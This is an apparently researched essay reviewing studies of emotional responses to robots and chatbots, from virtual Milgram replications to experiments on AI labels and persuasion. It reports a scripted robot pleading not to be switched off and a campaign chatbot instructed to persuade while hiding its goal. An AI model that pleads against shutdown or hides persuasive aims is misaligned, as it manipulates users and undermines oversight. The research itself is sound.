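In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, but the participants did not know this. In one version, 65 per cent of them continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams.

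Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated Milgram's procedure with a victim the participants knew was a computer character. The 34 participants, staff and students at University College London, wore 3D glasses in a room with images projected on three walls and the floor. Each sat at a desk with a shock machine and saw the character, a woman of about 30, behind a window. They read her a word and four others, and she had to remember which of the four was paired with the first. After each wrong answer, they turned up the voltage and pressed a button, which set off a buzz.

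Twenty-three people saw and heard the woman throughout. She showed more and more discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward after the second-to-last shock. For the other 11, a partition hid her after a short introduction. Her answers then appeared as text, and she never protested.

| | Saw and heard her | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 of 23 | 0 of 11 |
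| Had wanted to stop | 12 of 23 | 1 of 11 |
| Heart rate at rest (beats per minute) | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Heart rate at the start of the test | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Heart rate at the end of the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Typical wait when she did not answer question 28 | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Heart rates rose in both groups when the test began, but they kept rising only among the people who could see the woman. The researchers also measured skin conductance with electrodes on two fingers. It rises when a person is aroused, because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. Skin conductance was higher in the group that saw her, but only during the later shocks, when she was in more distress.

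People who saw her also had more and larger jumps in skin conductance in the few seconds around each button press. Most of these jumps came before people could have reacted to the buzz, so they were not merely startled by a noise, though some may have been bracing for a scream.

The waiting times are perhaps the most convincing result. The instructions said that silence counted as a wrong answer, and the experimenter had repeated this earlier in the test, so participants had no reason to wait when the woman stared at them after question 28. Yet one waited 78 seconds, and eight read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did. Two people later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers while reading, to help her.

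The participants could have been playing along. The experimenter sat next to them, and five of the 12 who wanted to stop said they knew Milgram's study well, so they may have known how a decent person ought to behave. The withdrawals are also weaker evidence than they look. All six came from the larger group, which could see the woman, but that would happen about one time in 13 even if seeing her made no difference. The researchers had also excluded someone from that group who stopped after only five shocks. But heart rate and skin conductance, which are hard to fake, changed in the same direction as the behaviour and what people said about their own bodies.

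The experiment is weaker evidence about text chatbots. The text group neither saw the woman nor received any protests, so the results can't show whether typed protests would have upset them, as Slater and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also had no group that believed it was shocking a human. Slater and colleagues judged only that the reactions were similar to those in Milgram's studies but less intense.

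### A robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let people choose whether to switch off a robot, which would be an easy decision with an ordinary appliance. Each of the 85 participants, nearly all students, first spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers said they were testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's scripted replies. For about half the participants, the robot joked and talked about its own tastes, and for the rest it kept to the task.

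A voice from a loudspeaker then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, the robot replied, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot protested at being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 13 to 42. Those who switched the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average before trying to if it protested, and 4.7 seconds if it stayed silent. Of the 14 people who left a robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will.

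The refusals are better evidence of sympathy than the delay. People waited longest (14.4 seconds) when a robot that had been businesslike suddenly pleaded, and only 6.2 seconds when a chatty one did. Yet they liked the businesslike robot less, so if the delay measured sympathy, they should have waited less time for that robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst conflicted with people's impression of the robot and that they needed time to make sense of it. If so, novelty partly explains the delay. Waiting times for the businesslike robot also varied so much that a few very slow people may account for much of the average.

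Even the refusals have other possible explanations. The participants knew cameras were filming them, and they had just heard that the computer was still saving their data. Some may have obeyed the robot as they would obey a notice that says "do not unplug", and two said they were afraid of doing something wrong. Researchers could test how many people comply without an appeal to pity by having the robot give a technical reason for staying on.

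People are also much less protective of a robot when someone in authority tells them to harm it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that repeated Milgram's experiment with a robot as the victim. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, though they showed compassion and discomfort. In the matching experiment with a human victim, 40 per cent did. In another study, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed.

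### Watching someone hurt a toy dinosaur

People can also react to cruelty towards a robot when they only watch it. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. In one video a person treated it kindly, and in another a person tortured it. Viewers were more physiologically aroused during the torture video, and afterwards they reported more negative feelings and concern for the robot.

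The study also tested whether the robot's novelty affected the response. Some viewers had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand and others had never seen it, but this made no difference. However, ten minutes is hardly enough to get used to a robot, and the study was small.

Because a violent video might arouse people whoever the victim is, the team added videos of a human and of an inanimate object for a second study, later published as *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014). Fourteen people watched the videos while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. The kind videos showed people petting the robot and a human getting a massage, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*. In the harsh ones, the victim was shaken, dropped or suffocated with a plastic bag.

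Kindness to the robot and to the human produced similar activity in the limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. Harsh treatment produced much more activity there when the victim was human. The viewers' own answers followed the same pattern, with some empathy for the robot but more for the human. The similar response to kindness is weaker evidence than the different response to harsh treatment, because a study of 14 people could miss even a fairly large difference. A doll or a stuffed animal might have had the same effect, so the result may not depend on anything special about robots.

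Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of the brain's response was larger for painful pictures of either kind of hand. The earlier part was larger only for painful pictures of human hands, which the researchers took as a sign that empathy for robots starts more weakly. But the difference between human and robot hands was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a weaker start is only tentative.

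### Unfair offers from a computer

The bargaining experiments that Skowron's team cited are the best-known evidence that people react less strongly to a machine. They use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, yet people often reject very low offers.

Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people while they responded to offers to split 10 dollars. The players first met ten people who they thought would be their partners. They then received ten offers attributed to those people and ten attributed to a computer. The researchers had fixed both sets of offers in advance and made them identical, so only the believed source differed.

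The players rejected offers of one or two dollars more often when they thought a person, rather than a computer, had made them. Unfair offers also produced a stronger response in the anterior insula when players thought they came from a person. This region is active in pain, disgust and anger. Players with a stronger response there rejected more of the unfair human offers.

These results fit the idea that a machine's unfairness makes people less angry than a person's does, but neither proves it. The insula also responds to hunger, thirst and general arousal, so a scan cannot identify anger. Rejecting an offer also punishes the proposer only if the proposer is a person. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual game with a version in which the proposer keeps the money even if the other player rejects the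 offer. Rejections were lowest in that version, and the researchers concluded that preferences about how the money is shared explain rejections better than emotions do. People could therefore be just as annoyed by a computer's unfair offer as by a person's and still accept it.

Results from skin conductance studies differ on whether the body reacts less to a computer than to a person. *Affective state and decision-making in the Ultimatum Game* (2006) found that skin conductance in 30 students was higher for unfair offers than for fair ones, but only when the offers came from humans. In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* (Dunn, Evans and colleagues, 2012), 51 people reported more anger about unfair offers from humans than about those from a computer, and rejected the human offers more often, but their skin conductance and heart rate did not differ significantly between the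 two.

The way Dunn's team chose people for this comparison may have hidden a difference. The team compared bodily responses to rejected and accepted offers, so it could include only the 32 people who had both accepted and rejected offers from each source. This excluded anyone who rejected unfair offers from humans but accepted every offer from the computer, and such people probably react least to a computer.

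### How far the measures agree

The different measures agree fairly well that people respond to something they know is a machine. Slater's participants and Pleo's viewers reported feeling worse when their bodies were more aroused, and many of the people who spared Horstmann's robot said they pitied it. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to have produced all of this.

Self-reports and measures of body and behaviour agree less well on whether people respond more weakly to a machine than to a person. Brain scans and ratings both showed less empathy for a mistreated robot than for a human. But Dunn's participants reported more anger at humans, although their skin responses showed no such difference. Aharoni and Fridlund's participants smiled more at a supposed human without reporting that they felt any different. A study that uses only one kind of measure could therefore miss a real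 difference.

Bodily measures can't be assumed to be more accurate than ratings, either. In Dunn's study, people whose skin reacted more to the offers they rejected than to those they accepted also rejected more offers, but only if they were good at sensing their own heartbeat.

### Few bodily measurements with language models

Nearly all of these experiments used a character with a face or a body, and most predate language models. Researchers have since recorded people's bodily responses while they use newer systems, but seldom to find out whether a conversation affected them emotionally.

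*Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) compared an empathetic animated "digital human" with a neutral one. Almost every measure of beat-to-beat variation in heart rate differed between the two, and the empathetic version produced more jumps in skin conductance, a measure of sweating. The brain recordings were noisy and showed no clear difference. The sweating may have been a sign of unease rather than of feeling understood, because some participants said that talking to the empathetic version made them nervous.

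A lower heart rate is just as hard to interpret. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), 30 people who used a chatbot to manage stress wore a ring that recorded their heart rate. It was lower during conversations than in the hours before and after. The paper sensibly does not credit the chatbot, because the researchers did not adjust for physical activity, and people tend to sit still while they chat. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) is less cautious. It found that heart rates tended to be lower with a robot than with a human partner, and it concludes that people were more relaxed with the robot. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and a low heart rate can also mean boredom.

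Other studies took physiological measurements for different purposes. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found no significant change in heart rate or skin conductance when people worked with the AI assistant Copilot, but the tasks were not emotional. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) used brain recordings to estimate mental effort and agreement. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people argued aloud with a chatbot while a headset measured their heart rate and pupils, but the aim was to study how a chatbot that adapts to these signals persuades people.

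There is also some evidence on the effect of labels alone. *A funny companion* (2025) recorded brain activity while people read jokes they attributed to either an AI or a human, and found distinct responses to the two. The AI group had chatted with GPT-4 for three minutes beforehand, but the recordings are from when they read the jokes.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with true labels, false labels or no labels. Any label drew early attention, and false labels seemed to make people reassess the face, but a later brain signal linked to emotional engagement did not change. The study involved no conversation, so it shows only that people can notice and process a label on a picture without a detectable change in their emotional response to the picture.

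Labels may matter more for some emotions than others. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with photographs of real people, some labelled as AI-generated. When viewers believed a smiling face was AI-generated, most of the usual early emotional response to it disappeared, but their response to angry faces did not change. Similarly, in the ball game, being left out hurt people even when they thought a computer was excluding them.

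There is therefore little bodily evidence about emotional conversations with language models. A useful experiment would record skin conductance, heart rate and voice while people described a real problem to a language model. The researchers would randomly vary whether the replies were warm or indifferent, and whether participants believed that a person or an AI was writing them. They would also need a group that described a problem without getting any reply, because talking about something painful can itself raise the heart rate.

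## Why do people respond if they know it is a machine?

Some explanations have fallen out of favour. Healthy adults treat computers socially in one experiment after another, so the main reason can't be that people are young, know little about computers or have psychological problems, an old view that von der Pütten and colleagues describe. Nass's team found that people who reacted socially to a computer were not thinking of its programmer, which counts against several philosophers' suggestion that people are really responding to the programmer. That suggestion fits language models even less well, because no programmer writes their replies.

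The remaining explanations are compatible. In a single conversation, a person might thank a chatbot out of habit, tease it as a game, and feel better because its advice was good.

### Habit

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People acting mindlessly rely on distinctions they drew in the past and don't notice what is new about a situation. A computer may use words, respond to what someone does or fill a human role such as teacher. People normally get these cues from each other, so the cues trigger a familiar social script, which people follow without asking whether it applies. Nass and his colleagues called this response "ethopoeia".

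They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics". Their participants denied this belief and said that treating a computer socially would be inappropriate. Yet they rated a computer with a female voice as more competent on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more competent on computers. In another experiment, people rated a computer more positively when it complimented them, even if they knew the compliments were random.

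Habit can't be the whole explanation, because people's beliefs about their partner also change how they respond to the same cues. Students in the desert survival task were far more sociable, and more hostile, towards a supposed person than towards a supposed program that used the same script. An AI label also usually makes the same reply seem less empathic. Other results come closer to what we would expect from habit alone. Being left out of a ball game hurt even when a computer did the excluding, and the animated woman's nodding affected people more than the label did.

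People also vary in how readily they respond. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, report that 97 per cent of the children in one study returned a robot's greeting and offer of a handshake. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 per cent of people returned a robot's greeting, while in a laboratory only 40 per cent returned a greeting from a robotic wheelchair. Clark and Fischer conclude that the response cannot be automatic. That conclusion goes a little too far, since people can override a habit, and many also ignore a human who greets them in a lobby.

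A more direct test is whether people respond more when they think less. *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022) describes a 2010 study by Lee that tested this with flattery from a computer. If thinking less makes people respond more, those whose minds were busy should have been easier to flatter, but they became more suspicious of the computer's feedback. People who were less inclined to think analytically did respond more socially, though Lee doubted that being less analytical was the same as being mindless.

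Other studies support the habit explanation. In *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012), Kim and Sundar varied whether a health website had a human-like character and how interactive it was. Participants denied treating the site as human but still described it in human terms. This is only moderately strong evidence, because people can call a website friendly without meaning much by it. Xu and colleagues mapped how 834 people compared technologies for trustworthiness and for the sense of dealing with a social being. They concluded that mindlessness explained the pattern better than deliberate thought did. However, these comparisons may not reveal much about what people are thinking during a conversation.

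Nass and Moon admitted that their approach "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". Mindlessness probably explains small courtesies, such as typing "please" to a chatbot. It is a less convincing explanation when someone spends half an hour choosing the words to describe their divorce, because that person is thinking about what they write.

### A threshold for known machines

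Knowing that the partner is a machine plays a bigger role in Blascovich's threshold model. In this model, people respond socially when they have enough evidence that they are in meaningful communication with somebody. That evidence comes from believing that a human is in control and from the partner's realistic behaviour. If there is less of one, there has to be more of the other.

In a hypothetical example, a character needs 10 points to get a social response. It gets 8 points if the person believes a human controls it and 2 if they believe a program does. It gets another 3 points for stiff behaviour or 9 for lifelike behaviour.

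| | Stiff behaviour | Lifelike behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Believed human** | 11: people respond | 17: people respond |
| **Believed program** | 5: people don't respond | 11: people respond |

The model therefore predicts that the label will matter when behaviour is stiff, but not when it is lifelike. Some experiments in virtual reality support part of this. Von der Pütten and colleagues describe one in which people kept a normal social distance from a software character only if its eyes followed them. A later experiment found the full predicted pattern, at least among women, but von der Pütten and colleagues' own experiment with the nodding woman did not.

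The model is harder to reconcile with experiments that used much cruder machines. Nobody could have mistaken Klein's apologetic questionnaire for a person, yet people played longer after its sympathetic replies. The computer in the ball game did even less, and people still responded to it.

Skowron and colleagues cite people's weaker reactions to a computer's unfair offers as counterevidence. The model correctly predicts these weaker reactions, because the computer in those bargaining games shows no realistic behaviour. But it also predicts weaker reactions to the computer in the ball game, where exclusion by a computer hurt about as much as exclusion by humans.

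Language models should be the best case for the threshold model, since they often write well enough to pass for a person. If they are over the threshold, the AI label should stop mattering. But in Yin's study, the label lowered ratings of Bing's replies by about as much as it lowered ratings of the human ones. This isn't a perfect test, because a more comforting reply is not necessarily a more realistic one. Supporters could say that different emotional responses have different thresholds, with a low one for feeling hurt and a high one for feeling cared about. That may well be true, but unless they can say in advance where each threshold lies, the threshold model will fit almost any result.

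### Pretence

People also respond emotionally to characters in novels and films, and nobody thinks this shows that they are confused. Philosophers have nevertheless found it puzzling. In 1975 Colin Radford asked how the fate of Anna Karenina can move us. Three claims all seem true, but they can't all be:

- Readers feel pity for Anna Karenina.
- Readers know that she never existed.
- Nobody can pity a person without believing that the person exists.

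Radford accepted all three claims and concluded that our responses to fiction are incoherent. Kendall Walton rejected the first claim, at least taken literally. In *Fearing Fictions* (1978) he imagined Charles, who watches a horror film about a green slime. Charles's heart pounds and he grips his chair, but he doesn't run out of the cinema or warn anyone. Walton thought Charles was not really afraid of the slime, but was playing a game of make-believe in which his pounding heart counted as fear. Many philosophers reject the third claim instead, because vividly imagining something can be enough to cause an emotion.

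People can respond emotionally to a chatbot they know is a machine, much as readers can be moved by Anna Karenina while knowing she is fictional. Clark and Fischer offer an explanation close to Walton's, arguing that people see a social robot as a depiction of a social being, like a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. A statue of David is a block of marble, a likeness and, in the viewer's imagination, a young man about to fight Goliath. A robot is similarly a machine, a likeness and an imagined character. Film viewers imagine being in the character's world, but people imagine the character of a robot or puppet as present in their own, so they can talk to it. Clark and Fischer include voice assistants such as Siri, so their account extends naturally to chatbots.

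One of their examples is a robot called Smooth, which brought glasses of water to three Danish adults. When it said "Cheers!", one of them, whom they call Beth, lifted her glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms and could not drink. She then laughed and spoke to her friends in Danish, though the robot had been speaking English. This would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. Beth treated the robot as a character one moment and an object the next. Neither habit nor the threshold model explains such quick changes well, but people make them all the time with puppets.

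The account also explains why some people don't respond. Fischer calls people who go along with a robot's social behaviour "players" and the rest "non-players". In one study, Sony's robot dog Aibo greeted people and asked how they were before they guided it along a route. Clark and Fischer print four people's answers. Three returned the greeting, and the fourth paused for two seconds and then told the robot to go straight. In another case, about half of the visitors to a university's robot receptionist typed a greeting first. These visitors were also more polite, made more small talk and told the robot more about themselves than the others did.

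The emotions people feel while pretending are real. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which 150 women watched five minutes of the film *Steel Magnolias*, in which a mother grieves for her daughter. About one in five cried, and the others showed bodily changes consistent with sadness. Owners of the robot dog Aibo wrote in an online forum that they loved it as one of the family, yet three-quarters of their posts used words like "toy", "battery" or "computer".

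The main disagreement is about how people act on such emotions. Theatre audiences don't climb on stage to save a character from a stabbing. Clark and Fischer imagine a woman who sees a forklift truck injure a man. They say she would rush to help him, but if the truck hit a robot, she would take her time and contact the owner. Critics objected that this was a guess about how people would behave, and gave examples of people who refused to hit or switch off robots and of soldiers who risked their lives to save one. Some of Horstmann's participants also left a robot on when it begged them to.

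I think these examples are weaker evidence against the account than they first appear, because people can choose to spare a robot, whereas a film audience has no way to help a character. Children who put dolls to bed and take care not to drop them are still pretending. Soldiers who risk their lives for a robot are harder to explain, though a robot that clears mines is also worth saving because it is useful.

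In *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer responded to some critics who had argued that people see robots as real social agents. They replied that if a robot is merely "seen as" a real agent, then it isn't one, so it must be a depiction. But Malle and Zhao (2023) separate the claim that robots are depictions from the claim that people think of them as depictions, and this reply confuses the two. The critics' claim was about what people think. Someone who mistakes a waxwork for a museum guard doesn't think of it as a depiction, even though it is one.

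Byron Reeves, who had developed the media theory with Nass, made a different objection, that some responses involve no pretending. When the camera flies over a mountain ridge in an IMAX film, for example, viewers feel their stomachs rise. Clark and Fischer accept that such fast, involuntary responses are part of how people experience robots. In their revised account, people choose whether to play along, and once they do, many of their reactions are automatic. This makes the account more believable, but also harder to distinguish from an explanation based on habit.

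Pretence explains why people treat a chatbot as a listener better than it explains why talking to one helps them. Someone who tells a chatbot about their mother's death may be imagining a sympathetic character, but their grief is real. Pretence could explain why they say goodnight to the chatbot afterwards, but it is less clear why it would make them feel better about the death.

### The words do the work

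Being asked about a problem, putting a feeling into words and reading a good reply may help people, whoever or whatever wrote the reply. If so, their response to a machine needs little explanation. People also find comfort in self-help books without having met the author or mistaking the book for a friend.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. In Ho's experiment, people felt better after describing their feelings to a supposed chatbot, and Yin's participants felt more heard by better replies even when they thought a machine had written them. However, putting a feeling into words may not be enough, and the reply seems to matter too. In Klein's experiment, the frustrated players who could complain to the computer but got no response later gave up soonest.

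*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI replies over human ones for empathy. To find out why, the researchers studied the wording of replies and identified ten "tactics" that writers use to support someone, including paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice, asking questions and sharing a similar experience. In the first of two studies, they collected 303 replies from three language models and 290 from people with a background in psychology, all responding to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support.

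Independent readers rated the models' replies as more empathic, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 compared with 3.71 for the human ones (*d* of about 0.4). The models' replies were also remarkably alike. The researchers gave each tactic a letter and turned every reply into a string, so that one which paraphrased, validated, paraphrased again and then gave advice became PVPA. They then looked for a pattern that fitted as many strings as possible. The first part of it was:

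X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

In the template, a question mark marks an optional step, and a plus sign means one or more of the bracketed tactics, in any order. The reply may open with an expression of emotion (X), such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then paraphrases (P) and validates (V), perhaps adds another expression of emotion or some encouragement (E), and goes on to advice (A), information (I) and more paraphrasing. The full template continues by alternating reassurance with advice. The template fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies but only 40 per cent of the human ones.

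In the second study, the researchers applied the same template to newer models and to popular comments by Reddit users. It fitted 60 to 83 per cent of the models' replies and 6 per cent of the comments. The Reddit users described an experience of their own in 68 per cent of their comments, whereas the models in the first study never did.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models' replies do well because people like this template. This is plausible, since ELIZA succeeded with much cruder paraphrasing. A direct test would rewrite human replies to follow the template and see whether people liked them more. The readers were also judging replies to other people's posts. Someone who gets the same kind of reply every evening may start to notice the formula, which could be one reason Kirk's warm chatbots became less engaging over the month.

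Rubin's participants reported fewer positive and more negative feelings when they thought an AI had written the same replies, so the words alone don't explain how people felt. In this respect, a reply is more like a birthday card than a self-help book, because who sent the card matters more than the printed verse. The words seem to account for much of the response to a machine, and the belief that a machine sent them accounts for part of the difference from how people respond to a person.

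A machine also offers freedom from judgement, whatever the quality of its words. This explains why some people respond better to a machine than to a person, as Raveendhran and Foulk found with people whose supervisor had been rude. Here, knowing that they are talking to a machine causes the benefit, whereas in the other explanations that knowledge makes no difference or weakens the response. People should therefore lose some of the benefit if they start to believe that the machine has opinions about them.

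### Doubt about the machine's mind

Some people who know that they are talking to a machine think it might have feelings, so their concern for it needs no special explanation.

Many people do not rule out that a chatbot has experiences. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 people in the United States. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences, and people who used it more were more inclined to think so. But that group would include anyone who thinks a chatbot is very probably not conscious, and such a person probably doesn't worry much about its feelings.

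Survey questions about machine minds can also mean more than one thing. Clark and Fischer discuss a study in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said Robovie had feelings, but 89 per cent said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that the children were thinking of the character when asked about feelings and of the machine when asked about selling. When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38 per cent would not say yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not". Adults who say in surveys that ChatGPT has feelings may likewise be describing a character.

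Richard Dawkins hid his doubts about Claude's consciousness from it for fear of hurting its feelings. This is harder to explain as immersion, because nobody needs to spare the feelings of a character in a game, although someone absorbed in the game might do it anyway. Dawkins also wrote that he forgot he was talking to machines, so his case fits both immersion and uncertainty about whether Claude is conscious. Such uncertainty has a drawback, since a person who worries about upsetting a chatbot can no longer speak to it as freely.

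Doubt about whether machines can feel does not seem to cause most emotional responses to them. Most of Kirk's participants did not think AI was truly conscious, yet many chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Responding emotionally may also lead people to wonder about the machine's mind, since a month with one of Kirk's warm chatbots left people slightly more inclined to believe in AI consciousness. This could partly explain why frequent users in Colombatto and Fleming's survey were more open to the idea, although people who already thought ChatGPT might be conscious may have used it more.

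### Is it irrational to respond?

Radford thought it was incoherent to pity Anna Karenina, and one could say the same of feeling comforted by a chatbot. Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s, makes a different criticism. She argues that a machine can only pretend to have empathy. It has no body or childhood and has never lost anyone, so it can't know what grief is, however well it talks about it. Turkle also worries that people who get used to pretended empathy will expect less from one another.

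Whether the response is irrational depends on what causes it. Someone who feels better because a reply helped them see their problem differently has made no mistake, any more than a reader who learns from a book. Someone who talks freely because they believe a machine won't think less of them is probably right. A person who plays along with a character doesn't believe anything false either. Thanking a chatbot out of habit is somewhat misplaced, but it is no more irrational than flinching at a film.

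If people feel better only because they falsely believe a chatbot cares about them, Turkle's criticism applies to them. The effect of labels suggests that many people already allow for this, since they rate machines lower for sharing feelings and caring but hardly lower for understanding. Replika's users could grieve over the changed chatbot without any false belief, because they had lost something they valued, but pity for the chatbot itself makes sense only if it could suffer.

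Turkle's worry about lower expectations applies even if nobody is deceived and the benefit is real. A person could understand exactly what a chatbot is, benefit from it every day and gradually stop bothering with friends who are less patient. That would be a bad outcome, but trials that last a month can't show whether it happens in the long term.

### Separating pretence from the words

Asking people whether they were pretending probably won't settle which explanation is right. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, argues that people may have little insight into how they think about a robot, so their reports could be incomplete or wrong. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning people a way to interpret a reply and testing whether that interpretation changes how they feel.

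Participants would each describe a real problem to a language model, knowing it was a machine. The model would write two replies to each person, one following the template Gueorguieva found and one polite but vague, and the software would pick one at random. Participants would then receive instructions on how to read it. Half would imagine a character who had listened to them and was now answering. The other half would read the reply as text produced by software, as they might read a passage in a self-help book. Because the model would already have written the replies, the instructions could not affect the wording.

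If pretence causes the benefit, people who imagined a character should feel better than those who read a page. If the words themselves cause it, the good reply should help both sets of readers equally, and the way they read should make little difference. With 125 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.25 between the two ways of reading. Testing whether the good reply helps one set of readers more than the other would take about four times as many people.

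Some participants would ignore their instructions, so the researchers should let everyone write back, which would help show who had done so. If someone who was told to treat the chatbot's text as a page thanked it or asked how it was, they were probably imagining a listener anyway. Telling participants to imagine a listener might also suggest that they should feel comforted. The researchers could reduce this problem by measuring mood again that evening, in what looked like a separate survey.

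## Does knowing protect people from misplaced trust and manipulation?

An emotional response to a chatbot is often harmless, but it may make a person easier to influence. A friendly chatbot can recommend a product, argue for a policy or plead with its user not to log off. Someone who knows it is a machine might be more wary of it than someone who thinks it is human.

People can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing what its owner has instructed it to do, though the two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse. Knowing that a car salesman is human, for example, doesn't protect a customer. It helps more to know that he earns a bonus for selling one particular car.

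In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people resist influence when they recognise that somebody is trying to influence them, an idea called the persuasion knowledge model. If they were right, knowing that a chatbot is being used to influence them should protect people better than knowing that it is a machine.

### An AI label and a statement of purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of knowledge in one experiment. They asked 1,500 UK adults how much they supported a policy, had them talk to a chatbot that argued for it, and then asked again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing this goal. Everyone read that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy".

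One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the chat that labelled the content as AI-generated, and a banner throughout the conversation. A third group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

| What people saw | Number of people | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
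|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and the plausible range for the label's effect was only about 2 points in either direction. This is much stronger evidence of no difference than the comparison between the bartender program and its hidden operator.

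The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 or 99 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly three in ten people in the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have been more easily persuaded if they had believed the chatbot was human. Experiments that varied what people believed suggest they would not have been. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert. Most believed the label, but it had no effect on how persuasive the messages were. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar result for live conversations.

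Reading the chatbot's instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 9.3. People who had read them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt about 5 points out of 100 colder towards the chatbot, though they were no angrier. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they did not simply leave early.

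It is less clear which part of the disclosure protected them. Everyone already knew that a campaign for the policy had sent the chatbot, so the card may have worked mainly by revealing that somebody had told the chatbot to hide its goal, which would be a good reason to distrust a person too. A campaign that described its aims in its own words might lose much less influence.

The size of the reduction is also approximate, because the experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. If 2 points of each shift would have happened anyway, the instructions cut the chatbot's influence by about 60 per cent rather than half.

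### Warnings that a chatbot may be biased

A warning can also work without revealing a particular chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to language models that tried to change their political views. Some first read that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent (plausible range 37 to 60 per cent).

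The reductions were small in points, about 1.8 out of 100 in the first experiment, which covered housing policy, and a little over 3 in the second, which covered a range of other issues. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this protected them no better than the general warning did.

People's overall trust in AI hardly changed. This is reassuring, because a warning that put people off AI altogether could keep them from getting useful advice. But the result doesn't show that they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

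DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people about a chatbot's bias can make it less effective at correcting their false beliefs. In their experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT tried to correct it. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its influence by 28 per cent. Participants who saw the message pushed back more and were less receptive.

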